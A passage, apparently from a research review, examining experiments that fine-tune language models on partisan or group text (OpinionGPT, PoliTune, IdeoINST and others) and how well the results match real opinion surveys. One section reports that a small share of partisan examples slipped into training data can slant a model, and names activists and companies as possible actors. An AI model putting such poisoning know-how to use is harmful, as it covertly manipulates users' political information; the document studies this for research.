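The liberal and conservative versions differ as expected on guns and socialism, and their full answers on guns contain arguments that liberals and conservatives actually make. On immigration, however, both answer in favour of stricter policies, as does every other version except the Latin American one. The short labels are unreliable. The German version is labelled "yes" on stricter gun laws, although its full answer is that there is no reason to change them. The versions for teenagers and old people are labelled "no", although their full answers begin with support for stricter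 laws. The table gives only one answer per question and has no row for the untuned Llama 2.

Haller and colleagues also ran a larger, automatic test. They had each version complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about various ideologies, then used a classifier to label the tone of the completions. If training had given the versions their groups' views, the liberal version's completions should have been more positive about liberalism and the conservative version's more positive about conservatism.

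| Subject | Positive, liberal version | Positive, conservative version | Negative, liberal version | Negative, conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberalism | 3.3% | 3.3% | 26.1% | 16.3% |
| Conservatism | 2.2% | 3.3% | 20.7% | 16.3% |
| Socialism | 2.7% | 2.3% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Capitalism | 10.2% | 3.4% | 27.3% | 29.5% |

The two versions are almost identical on socialism, even though they gave opposite answers when asked about it directly. The liberal version wrote more negatively about liberalism than the conservative version did, and more positively about capitalism. These differences may well be due to chance. The percentages for liberalism are all multiples of about 1/92, which suggests there were 92 prompts, so 26.1% and 16.3% would be 24 and 15 completions.

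Tone is also a poor measure of viewpoint. A sentence about liberalism's historical opponents can sound negative whatever the writer's politics, and a version trained on liberals' arguments with other liberals may have learned to criticise liberalism from the left. The versions for women and people over 30 wrote more positively about most subjects, which Haller and colleagues suggest may be because these groups are more polite on Reddit. The test therefore does not prove that the two political versions express the same views, but it also does not support the impression from the gun-law answers that training had clearly separated them.

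### How other identities leak in

Haller and colleagues trained one version to represent women, but its answer about gun laws includes "I'm an Aussie" and praises the strict rules in "our country". They call it leakage when a version trained to represent one group also takes on identities outside its label.

A woman who answers on AskWomen also has a nationality, an age and political views, and these affect what she writes. Training adjusts the model to predict all the words of her answer, whether or not they have anything to do with her gender. The model therefore learns from the mixture of people who post on the forum, and any single answer may sound like one of them. Filtering out people who post in several related forums removes someone who has answered as both a liberal and a conservative, but it can't separate the effect of a woman's gender from that of her nationality.

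Each adapter was trained only on its own forums, so the Australian answer must have come from AskWomen or Llama 2's earlier training, not from another version's data. Other answers have the same problem. The version for people over 30 answers as someone living "in a liberal state" with strict gun laws, which adds an American identity and a political setting to the age. The liberal version discusses the US constitution, although its label doesn't specify that it is American.

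Leakage makes it hard to compare groups. The women's version's answer supports stricter gun laws and the men's version's does not, but this difference may reflect nationality rather than gender. The women's answer is written as if by an Australian, and an Australian man might well have given a similar one. To get round this, a researcher could collect hundreds of answers from each version and compare only those from the same country. A researcher could also train on combined identities, such as conservative Germans, as Haller and colleagues planned to do, but each combination has less training data. If a quarter of the German answers came from conservatives, that would leave fewer than 3,000 to train on.

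Haller and colleagues also point out that the German version represents only Germans who post on that forum. Those who answer write in English, mostly to foreigners, and may explain their country differently than they would to each other.

### The forum's name in the prompt

Haller and colleagues put the forum's name in every prompt, in training and in use, so that the model's answers would reflect the forum's outlook rather than what the model had learned in pretraining. But the name could also make the model rely more on its pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data probably included many Reddit discussions, so the name "AskConservatives" may be enough to make the model answer like a conservative without any tuning.

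Suppose the untuned model has a bias score of -0.50 with an ordinary prompt and -0.10 when the prompt names the conservative forum. If the tuned model scores +0.20 with the same name in its prompt, the total shift is 0.70, of which 0.40 would come from the name alone and only 0.30 from the training. Haller and colleagues did not test the untuned model with the forum names in its prompt, so the actual contribution of each is unknown.

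Removing the name from the tuned model's prompt would not fully solve the problem, because the adapter was trained only on questions that included the name and might behave oddly without it. Training a second set of adapters without the names would be better. Researchers could also put the liberal forum's name in the conservative adapter's prompt. If the answers stayed conservative, the viewpoint would be in the adapter, and if they turned liberal, the name would account for most of the effect.

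### Preference training on pairs of answers

OpinionGPT was trained on what members of a group had written, with no signal that other answers were worse. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) added such a signal in *PoliTune* by using preference training. They trained only adapters for two open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They took right-wing material from Truth Social and left-wing material from Reddit forums associated with the Democrats.

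A larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, prepared the data. It first discarded posts that had little content or did not fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction that the post could answer, producing 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples for ordinary fine-tuning. To make the preference data for DPO, it wrote two new answers to an instruction, one expressing the intended view and one opposing it, producing 2,800 right-wing and 2,300 left-wing pairs.

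One right-wing pair is about checking the credibility of sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer recommends the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one recommends the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC. The same model wrote both answers, so they probably differ little in length and style.

But Llama 3 wrote the answers in these pairs, using the group's posts only as starting points. Agiza and colleagues used it because social media posts are often badly argued and inconsistent in style. The trained model therefore learns Llama 3's version of a conservative or left-wing answer, which may be closer to a stereotype than to what users of Truth Social would say. The ordinary fine-tuning examples kept the original posts as answers, so they are a better test of how the group's own writing affects a model.

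Agiza and colleagues checked the models at intervals during training. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts from 0 (strongly left-leaning) to 20 (strongly right-leaning), with 10 as neutral. The prompts asked about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. The ideology question was listed twice, so there were only four different questions, and all of them openly invited a partisan answer. Agiza and colleagues also gave the models the compass test.

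After Llama 3 was trained on the Truth Social posts, its scores rose close to 20. Agiza and colleagues report that preference training also moved both models in the intended direction, and that the compass results agreed. They published the scores only as charts, so readers cannot calculate the exact shift or tell whether preference training moved the models further than ordinary fine-tuning did. The clearest difference between the two methods was in the quality of the replies. After fine-tuning on social media posts, Llama gave short replies without capital letters, while after preference training it wrote full paragraphs with arguments.

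Some sample answers in *PoliTune* are less consistent than the scores suggest. After right-wing training, Mistral calls itself "a conservative" and describes public education as "a joke". After left-wing training, it supports public education as a right but calls itself "a libertarian". Llama, apparently after left-wing preference training, strongly agrees that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a position more often associated with the economic right. It gives left-wing reasons, saying that lower inflation leads to a fairer economy and helps people whom growth has left behind. A judge that reads the arguments could score this answer as left-leaning, while the compass test, which records only the agreement, could score it as right-leaning.

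Agiza and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, which here means training on plain posts without any instructions, and found it much less effective at moving a model across the political compass. They argue that it is therefore an inefficient way to induce a viewpoint. Their evidence is a single chart, but it fits the small shifts that Feng and colleagues found.

In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, Reda describes the training as "about a day on a laptop computer", compared with the months and millions of dollars it takes to build the original model. The experiments actually ran on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor, which is still far less equipment than pretraining requires.

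### Later experiments

Preference training also works with text from political parties. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used a collection of election manifestos in which experts had labelled the policy in each sentence. The researchers chose policies that divide left and right, such as privatisation, and built two sets of 20,000 examples. In the left-wing set, the preferred answer was to agree or disagree, whichever expressed the left-wing position. The right-wing set reversed this. They then used DPO to train adapters for two multilingual models.

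Training on right-wing writing could make a model significantly less left-leaning without making it right-leaning. Readers can easily miss this when a researcher reports only the shift. A model whose bias score goes from -0.50 to -0.10 has moved 0.40 towards the right, but it still gives more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Most models start on the left, so the same amount of training in each direction can produce one model that is clearly left-wing and another that is near the centre.

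*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers five American political positions instead of two. The researchers first trained broadly left-wing, centrist and right-wing models. They then trained the left-wing model further to produce two different left-wing positions, and did the same on the right. The training examples included questions with answers and exercises in ranking political statements. The two models on each side share a starting point, so any accident in the first stage affects both. The two left-wing models, for example, are therefore not independent evidence that left-wing training works.

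The best-controlled experiment used continued pretraining. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied news that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers. This writing represents a government's position more than a population's, but the question is the same. They continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which OpinionGPT also used, on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news; state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date; and a random sample of web text. Each trained model then went through the same standard post-training in English.

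The researchers asked the models about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared their answers with the base model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the base model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on scripted news, unscripted news or random web text made favourable answers more likely, and scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the model trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy".

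Waight and colleagues used the web text to control for the effect of training on Chinese in general. The matched news is a stricter comparison because it covers similar events and also comes from state-controlled newspapers, which isolates the effect of the government's wording and emphasis. The experiment also shows that continued pretraining on a little text can noticeably change a model's answers, at least when its earlier training data included little about the subject in that language. Llama 2's training data had included relatively little Chinese, whereas RoBERTa's and GPT-2's already included a great deal of American political writing before Feng and colleagues added more.

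### What the three early experiments did not control for

Feng, Haller, Agiza and their colleagues all trained the same starting model on different groups' text and mostly found differences in the expected direction. This is reasonable evidence that the content of the text matters, because if fine-tuning simply pushed every model to the left, the left-wing and right-wing versions would have moved together. The experiments are weaker at measuring how much of each model's movement came from the viewpoint.

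None of the three studies subtracted the effect of a control model. Feng and colleagues came closest by training models on centrist news and non-political Reddit posts, but they described the partisan models' shifts relative to the original model. Haller and colleagues had no neutral adapter, and Agiza and colleagues trained no model on balanced pairs.

The omission could be serious for PoliTune in particular. Kamal and colleagues later tuned close relatives of its two models on neutral text. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score on the compass by an average of 4.3 points, and mathematics questions moved Llama 3's by 3.2. Both shifts are larger than the average shifts that Feng and colleagues got from partisan text. Neutral text had little effect on another model, Gemma 3, whose economic score changed by less than 0.01 after training on film reviews. These figures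 can't simply be subtracted from PoliTune's results, because the model versions and training differed. But the variation shows that each model needs its own control.

The three papers also don't report repeating the viewpoint training with different random seeds. Feng and colleagues used ten seeds, but only to generate GPT-2's answers. The lack of repeated training runs matters most for RoBERTa's 6-point shift, the most striking result and the one people are most likely to quote.

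Partisan groups also differ in what they write about and how they write. Truth Social and Reddit have different users, conventions and favourite subjects, and people on one forum may write more angrily or more briefly than people on another. A model can learn these habits along with the politics, and a classifier or forced-choice test may then record some of them as viewpoint. Separating the habits from the viewpoint would require texts that cover the same subjects in the same style and differ only in position. Waight and colleagues partly achieved this by matching articles on topic and date.

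Finally, a model can move towards a group's side without reaching the group's views. A conservative version that opposes all gun laws has moved to the right, but it may be well to the right of most conservatives. Of the early experiments, only CommunityLM compared its results with a survey of the people concerned, and only on which of two parties liked someone more. Haller and colleagues did not check OpinionGPT's answers against any poll, but a later survey test did.

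## Do the tuned model's answers match what the group thinks?

Tuning can make a model overshoot the group it is meant to represent. Suppose 70% of conservatives oppose stricter gun laws, and an untuned model opposes them in 45% of its answers. If tuning raises this to 100%, the model has moved in the right direction but is now 30 percentage points from the group instead of 25. It also never gives the view of the conservatives who disagree. To match a group, a model has to reproduce the spread of the group's opinions and how opinions on different questions correlate.

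Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether OpinionGPT does this. One of them, Alan Akbik, helped to build it.

### OpinionGPT and the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey is an academic survey that asks people in many countries about politics, religion, trust and morality. Williams and colleagues used 193 questions from its 2017–2020 round to test a later version of OpinionGPT, which had adapters for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, instead of Llama 2. The survey covers only adults, so they left out the teenage adapter and compared the other ten adapters' answers with those of the matching groups of respondents.

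They also gave the untuned Phi-3 a persona prompt for each group, such as "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany", and tested it without a persona. Each of these 21 versions answered every question 500 times, for about two million answers in total.

Their first measure is the distance between a version's answers and its group's answers. For questions with ordered options, they use the Wasserstein distance, as Santurkar and colleagues had, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1. For questions without an order, the distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If the group splits 50%, 30% and 20% among three options and the model splits 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.2.

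The second measure is variance, which shows how much the answers to a question differ from each other. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the variance is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.25 if half are at each end. Picking at random from four ordered options gives about 0.14.

| | OpinionGPT | Persona prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from people's answers | 0.198 | 0.219 |
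| Average variance of answers | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Cases with the same answer every time, out of 1,930 | 25 | 98 |
| Unusable answers, lowest and highest group | 5.5%–14.4% | 5.1%–6.2% |

OpinionGPT's answers were closer than the untuned model's to those of all ten groups, and persona prompting was closer than the untuned model for every group except liberals. OpinionGPT was also closer than persona prompting for eight of the ten. Persona prompting made the answers too uniform. When told to answer as a liberal, Phi-3 never varied its answer to 17 of the 193 questions. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than the group's, but for liberals and conservatives, both methods produced less variety than people's answers.

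Fine-tuning has a small advantage. Williams and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced OpinionGPT's distance from 0.223 to 0.192, a larger change than the gap between the two methods, even though a higher temperature adds no information about any group. More varied answers tend to be closer to a survey in which people disagree, so some of OpinionGPT's advantage may come from variety alone.

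Some of that variety is also inconsistency. Reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, and by 0.29 for the women's adapter. Williams and colleagues therefore used each order for half of the answers. This balances out the shift in the average, but combining two sets of answers whose averages are 0.29 apart adds at least 0.02 to the variance. Some of the apparent disagreement among women is therefore just the adapter's tendency to pick options near the end of the list.

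The survey groups also don't perfectly match the Reddit groups. The survey's men come from every country it covers, and its liberals are anyone who identifies as left-wing, whereas the Reddit forums are in English and the political ones are mainly American. The distance compares each adapter only with its own group, so it can't show whether the German adapter is closer to Germans than to Americans. Without a neutral adapter, it can't show how much training on any Reddit text would have helped.

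### How opinions hang together

A model can do well on individual questions and still get the relationship between them wrong. In this invented example, three groups have average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for national pride and for support for strict immigration limits.

| Group | People: pride, limits | Model X: pride, limits | Model Y: pride, limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.7 |
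| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Model X has the right average for both questions, 0.5, and its scores are off by only 0.07 on average. But among people, prouder groups want stricter limits (a correlation of +1), while model X's answers show prouder groups wanting looser ones (-1). Model Y's scores are all off by 0.3, but they still show prouder groups wanting stricter limits. One method can therefore produce more accurate scores than another but match the correlations between questions less well.

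Williams and colleagues calculated such a correlation for every pair of questions, using the average answers of the ten groups. They left out 18 questions whose answers can't be averaged because the options have no order, leaving 175 questions and 15,225 pairs. They then compared the model's list of correlations with the survey's using two measures. The pattern match is the correlation between the two lists, and is high if the same pairs of questions go together in both. The typical error (the root mean square error) is how much a correlation in one list usually differs from its counterpart in the other. They also repeated the comparison after combining the questions into 12 broad topics.

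For reference, they scored survey data with the groups' averages shuffled separately for each question, and compared two random halves of the real respondents.

| | Pattern match, questions | Typical error, questions | Pattern match, topics | Typical error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 | -0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled survey | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
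| Two halves of the survey | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Persona prompting reproduced the pattern slightly better, but both methods did badly. A pattern match of 0.16 means the model's correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in the survey's. On broad topics, OpinionGPT's pattern was unrelated to people's. The two halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the human answers can't explain the poor match.

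Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, while persona prompts all rely on what a single model has learned about how groups differ. Leakage, such as when the women's adapter answers as an Australian, could also make the adapters diverge.

The test doesn't measure whether the model reproduces the combinations of views that individuals hold. If half of a group supports a carbon tax and half supports gun control, those could be the same people or entirely different ones. Phi-3 answered each question separately, so its answers can't be grouped by simulated person. Williams and colleagues propose having a model complete the whole survey with its earlier answers in view. They tested only one small model, in English, with one persona prompt per group, and a larger model might play the personas better.

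### Why Reddit is a skewed sample

OpinionGPT represented old people and people from the Middle East less well than other groups, possibly because few of them write on Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 adults, found that Reddit use is growing. But MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma* reports that only 26% of American adults use Reddit, and that adults under 30 are far more likely to use it than older people. Only some users post, and fewer still answer strangers' questions about their own country or politics.

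Moderation changes the sample further. Moderators usually have only a person's writing to judge by, so they could mistake a liberal who opposes gun control for a conservative visitor. Haller and colleagues also dropped deleted posts, so the training text leaves out questions that were later removed by moderators or by the people who asked them.

Upvotes can then turn a majority into near unanimity. Suppose a question gets 30 replies, 18 in favour of a policy and 12 against, and readers split the same way and upvote whatever they agree with. Every reply in favour gets more votes than any reply against, so the five most upvoted replies are all in favour, and the training text shows 100% support when the forum had 60%. This may partly explain why the liberal and conservative adapters' answers varied too little. It can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned model had the same problem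 with those two groups.

Pollsters have skewed samples too, but they can correct for them. If a poll reaches too few old people, the pollster gives each old person's answers more weight. Researchers can't do this with Reddit replies, because they rarely know the writer's age, education or income.

### Training on survey answers instead

Models can also be trained directly on the survey answers of representative samples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built the SubPOP dataset from 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups, which gave about 70,000 question-group pairs. The prompt names the group and asks the question, and an adapter learns to give each answer option a probability matching the share of the group that chose it.

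The penalty during training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If 70% of a group say yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the penalty is 0.7 × ln(0.7/p) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/(1 - p)). It is zero when p is 0.7, about 0.15 when p is 0.9, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Training therefore heavily penalizes a model that gives the minority's answer almost no probability. If a model is instead trained on a forum's top replies, its training data may not contain the minority's answer at all.

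Suh and colleagues tested the tuned models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys not in the training data. For Mistral 7B, the average distance from people's answers was 0.153 with the best persona prompt and 0.096 after tuning. Giving every option equal probability gave a distance of 0.178, and resampling the same human respondents gave 0.031. The tuned models did similarly well on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Across four models and both tests, tuning reduced the distance by 32–46% compared with the best alternative.

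One alternative combined several models tuned on text from different communities. It missed a group's most popular answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for persona prompting. But the distance between its distribution of answers and the group's was 0.285, which is worse than treating all the options as equally likely. The community text may not be the only cause of this distance, because another model combined the opinions into a final answer, and assistants tend to put most of their probability on one option.

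Suh and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers fit the group named in the prompt better than they fit other groups, a check missing from the OpinionGPT test. In the human data, groups with similar education give similar answers. The tuned Llama 2 reproduced this pattern, even for education levels absent from its training data, but the untuned model did not. Tuning also reduced the distance for age groups that were not in the training data, from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18–29.

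The improvement is large, but on average Llama 2 closed less than half of the gap between prompting and the human resample. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much survey data to reach 0.07. Unlike OpinionGPT, the method trains a model to predict how a named group will fill in a questionnaire, one question at a time. It is untested whether such a model would write like the group or get the links between the group's opinions right.

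### Adopted positions or imitation?

A model might pick a group's answers on a questionnaire without applying the group's outlook to new problems. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tested this more widely than most, using Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 models tuned on five positions from progressive left to conservative right. Their main source was a website that collects American politicians' statements. They sorted 447 politicians into the five positions by which bills they had sponsored together, and had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as personal opinions. The models therefore learned mainly from what politicians say, as reworded by GPT-4o, which may differ from what their voters think.

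After tuning, the progressive-left models were 7.4 points from the centrist ones on the political compass, compared with 2.4 points when the researchers only told untuned models which position to take. Neighbouring positions were harder to separate. On the economic axis, the progressive-left and left-wing models were 1.0 point apart, and the right-wing and conservative-right models were 1.9 points apart. Neither difference was statistically significant.

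Each model then decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in the US Congress, and its decisions gave it a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right) on the same scale as the politicians. Paschalides and colleagues treat a model as similar to a group of politicians if its score is within one standard deviation of the group's average. By that standard, 7 of the 15 tuned models matched their group, and so did 7 of the 15 untuned models with a persona prompt. The tuned models were somewhat closer on average, at 1.0 standard deviations compared with 1.3. Tuning had made the progressive-left models' quiz answers more extreme, but on the bills they scored 0.23–0.26, close to the average for left-wing politicians (0.25) and well to the right of progressive ones (0.11). The untuned models with a progressive-left prompt scored 0.11–0.15.

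There is some evidence that the models adopted the ideologies they were tuned on. They kept their leanings when the prompt did not name an ideology, so the leanings came from the weights. Naming the ideology made little further difference on most tests. But the training prompt described the model as having a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and told it to consider only its political views, and the tests seem to have kept this instruction. The bill task also gave the sponsor's party, so a model could have followed party lines regardless of the bill's content. Removing both cues would better test whether the models had learned a position or a role.

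### What else changes besides the viewpoint

In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) compared fine-tuning with role-play on effectiveness, persuasiveness, truthfulness and fairness. They had seven models play a left-wing or right-wing person, and fine-tuned two of them, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, on the preference data from PoliTune.

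The compass test and three model judges measured effectiveness. They show whether a model moved in the intended direction, but not whether it matches any group. Fine-tuning and role-playing both moved models in the intended direction, but the role-playing versions were usually to the left of the tuned ones, whichever side they were meant to represent. Fine-tuning was therefore better at overcoming the models' original lean, which matters mainly for right-wing targets. Larger models tended to shift further when they only role-played.

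In a test of persuasiveness, 192 Americans read arguments by different versions of the model on abortion, healthcare and a carbon tax. Versions that wrote more angrily about politicians in a separate task tended to change readers' opinions more (correlation 0.64). Because the anger scores came from that separate task, this does not show that angry arguments are more persuasive.

Fine-tuning generally made the models less accurate. On multiple-choice logic questions, right-wing tuning reduced Mistral's score from 51% to 27%, about what guessing would give, but left Llama's at 61%. Left-wing tuning reduced Mistral's score to 45% and Llama's to 51%. The right-wing models also gave more false answers to questions about common misconceptions. Korver and colleagues suspect the cause is the social media posts behind the training data, which nobody had checked for accuracy. On sensitive topics, right-leaning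 versions were less accurate than left-leaning ones. They report this as a link between stronger political alignment and less truthful answers, but their alignment scores run from left to right and don't measure strength.

To measure fairness, Korver and colleagues had the models complete sentences about 40 invented Americans, describing each person once as liberal and once as conservative. They scored the difference in tone from -10 (warmer towards liberals) to +10 (warmer towards conservatives). Mistral scored -3.25 when playing a left-wing person and +2.50 when playing a right-wing one, but only -1.25 and +0.50 after fine-tuning. Llama's scores also moved closer to zero. The tuned models were fairer to their opponents, but this does not show that they represent partisans more accurately, because real partisans may well be hostile to the other side and none completed the same sentences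 in the audit.

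## How does the induced bias differ between topics, and why does it spread?

Training a language model on one side's answers about immigration can also change what it writes about guns or taxes, even when those topics are absent from the fine-tuning data. This cross-topic spread suggests that a model can pick up a general political outlook from narrow examples. Later studies of spread build on an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who measured each topic separately with their bias score.

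### The IdeoINST dataset

Chen and colleagues built a dataset, IdeoINST, of questions sorted by topic, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. They began with Pew survey questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. Immigration had only 37 questions and gender and sexuality had 165, so they used GPT-4 to write more. They gave it five questions at a time, and it produced 20 new ones. They discarded any worded too similarly to an existing question and continued until every topic had at least 1,000. The final dataset has 6,156 questions.

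GPT-4 then wrote two answers to each question, both under 100 words and without naming a political side. One question was whether people should need a licence to buy any firearm. GPT-4 called this a sensible safety measure in the left-wing answer. In the right-wing answer, it cited the Second Amendment and recommended enforcing existing laws.

Some questions belong to more than one topic. A question about how courts treat black defendants concerns both race and crime, so if it were in the training data on race, a shift on crime would hardly count as spread. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 to check every question, and removed from the training data any that touched on another of the six topics. The filter applied only to the questions, so a right-wing answer about race could still praise individual responsibility, which is also a common theme in right-wing answers about the economy.

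The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 on one side of one topic at a time, using about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. This produced 12 versions of each model, and they tested every version on all six topics.

### What moved, topic by topic

The table shows how far Llama 2's bias score shifted after right-wing tuning. The shifts are calculated from the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning answers that Chen and colleagues published. Each row is a training topic and each column is a test topic.

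| Training topic | Guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned score) | -0.06 | -0.66 | -0.78 | -0.02 | -0.83 | 0.00 |
| Guns | +0.92 | +0.93 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.81 | +0.01 |
| Economy | +0.54 | +1.54 | +0.87 | +0.22 | +1.22 | +0.27 |
| Gender | +0.23 | +1.25 | +1.12 | +0.24 | +1.16 | +0.09 |
| Immigration | -0.20 | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.64 | -0.06 |
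| Race | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 | +0.11 | +1.34 | +0.16 |
| Science | +0.46 | +1.15 | +0.79 | +0.14 | +0.99 | +0.34 |

Right-wing training on race moved the model's score on the economy from -0.66 to +0.68, a shift of 1.34, which is as large as the shift on race itself. Training on science moved the economy score more than three times as much as it moved the science score.

Answers moved to the right in 27 of the 30 combinations in which the training and test topics differed. In the other three, training on guns left answers about immigration unchanged, and training on immigration moved answers about guns and science slightly to the left. Chen and colleagues illustrate their finding with a diagram in which right-wing training on immigration moves a model to the right on guns. GPT-3.5 shifted to the right by 0.75 in this case, but Llama 2 moved to the left.

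GPT-3.5 was more consistent. Its shifts on topics outside the training data ranged from 0.68 to 1.62, and it moved about 1.5 points to the right on race whether the training data was about race or the economy. For this model, the political leaning of the training answers mattered much more than their subject. Left-wing tuning moved Llama 2 to the left in all 30 combinations.

These figures may overstate the spread that ordinary users would see. Although the test prompt allowed neutral answers, it asked for a distinct political ideology and a clearly stated position. A model that has just learned to write right-wing answers may respond to such a request with another right-wing answer. It might answer a plain question much as it did before fine-tuning.

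### How much partisan data it takes

Chen and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs about gender, then tested it on the economy, immigration and race to see how little data is enough for bias to spread. With 100 left-wing pairs, its scores on the economy and race approached -1, and its score on immigration fell from near zero to about -0.7. Using 500 pairs moved the scores little further. With 100 right-wing pairs, the model moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration, where it shifted only gradually as the number of pairs grew.

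The comparison between the two sides is not quite fair, because GPT-4 wrote the right-wing answers about gender but later labelled only 43% of them as right-leaning. A sample of 100 would therefore contain about 43 clearly right-wing answers, compared with about 98 clearly left-wing ones in a left-wing sample of the same size. More strongly worded right-wing answers might have worked with less data.

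The researchers also mixed 1,000 partisan pairs about gender into the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a general dataset. The partisan pairs made up about 2% of the mixture but still substantially shifted the model's answers on the other topics. The right comparison for this shift is a model tuned on Alpaca alone, not the untuned model, because Alpaca by itself had moved Llama 2 to the left.

The number of partisan pairs stayed at 1,000, so the experiment shows that a large amount of other material does not cancel their effect. It does not show that any dataset with 2% partisan content, such as one with 20 partisan pairs among 1,000, will shift a model.

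A person who wanted to slant a model could still exploit this by slipping partisan examples into someone else's training data. Kristina Lerman, one of the researchers, describes this risk in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, an article by Blumenthal from her institute. Her examples are activists trying to influence an election and companies trying to undermine regulation. Chen and colleagues add that people who write or rate training answers could slant a model without meaning to.

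Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to slant, but their evidence that size itself matters is weak. They compared GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. After tuning, GPT-3.5 generally had the most extreme scores, followed by the larger Llama, the smaller Llama and GPT-2-XL. However, these models differ in much more than size. Only the two Llamas were pretrained on the same data, and the larger one often shifted less than the smaller one, partly because it started further to the left.

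### Is it only a change of style?

The tuned models might have learned partisan phrases instead of positions. For example, two of the sample right-wing answers about the economy contain the phrase "encourages entrepreneurship and job creation".

Chen and colleagues checked this with the 62 human-written statements of the political compass test. By the test website's scoring, left-wing tuning moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-wing tuning moved them towards the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic. The table uses Claude's labels instead and gives the range of shifts across the six training topics.

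| Model | Shift after left-wing tuning | Shift after right-wing tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | -0.52 to -0.71 | +0.03 to +0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | -0.35 to -0.65 | +0.63 to +0.89 |

Question style alone is unlikely to explain the spread in GPT-3.5, because a different judge found large shifts in both directions on unfamiliar statements. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2 after right-wing tuning. Training on race moved it by 1.34 points on IdeoINST's economy questions but by only 0.03 on the compass statements, equivalent to one of 62 answers changing from left to right. Some of the apparent spread in Llama 2 may therefore depend on the style of IdeoINST's questions, all of which GPT-4 either wrote or modelled on the same surveys.

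### Starting positions limit the shift

The bias score runs from -1 to +1, so a model that starts at -0.8 on a topic can move 1.8 points to the right but only 0.2 to the left. Dividing each shift by the largest possible shift in that direction gives a fairer comparison between topics. If the model moves from -0.8 to -0.95, that is 0.15 of a possible 0.2 points, or 75%.

The next table applies this to Llama 2. For each topic, it averages the shifts of the five models trained on the other topics, so it measures only spread.

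| Topic in the test | Untuned score | Average shift left | Share of room used | Average shift right | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | -0.83 | -0.12 | 71% | +0.96 | 53% |
| Gender | -0.78 | -0.16 | 71% | +0.74 | 41% |
| Economy | -0.66 | -0.27 | 80% | +1.03 | 62% |
| Guns | -0.06 | -0.62 | 66% | +0.30 | 28% |
| Immigration | -0.02 | -0.76 | 77% | +0.14 | 14% |
| Science | 0.00 | -0.57 | 57% | +0.09 | 9% |

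After left-wing tuning, the models' average shift on immigration was about six times their shift on race. Their near-neutral starting point on immigration made a large shift possible, although Chen and colleagues remark on how far the models moved despite it. As a share of the room they had to move left, the models shifted by similar amounts on both topics.

After right-wing tuning, Llama 2 ended up near the centre or slightly to the right of it on every topic, with average scores ranging from -0.04 on gender to +0.37 on the economy. The topics that had started furthest left therefore moved most. The limit does not explain the shifts to the right, because Llama 2 could have moved about a full point on guns, immigration and science but covered little of that distance. GPT-3.5 moved much further, covering more than half of the available distance on every topic.

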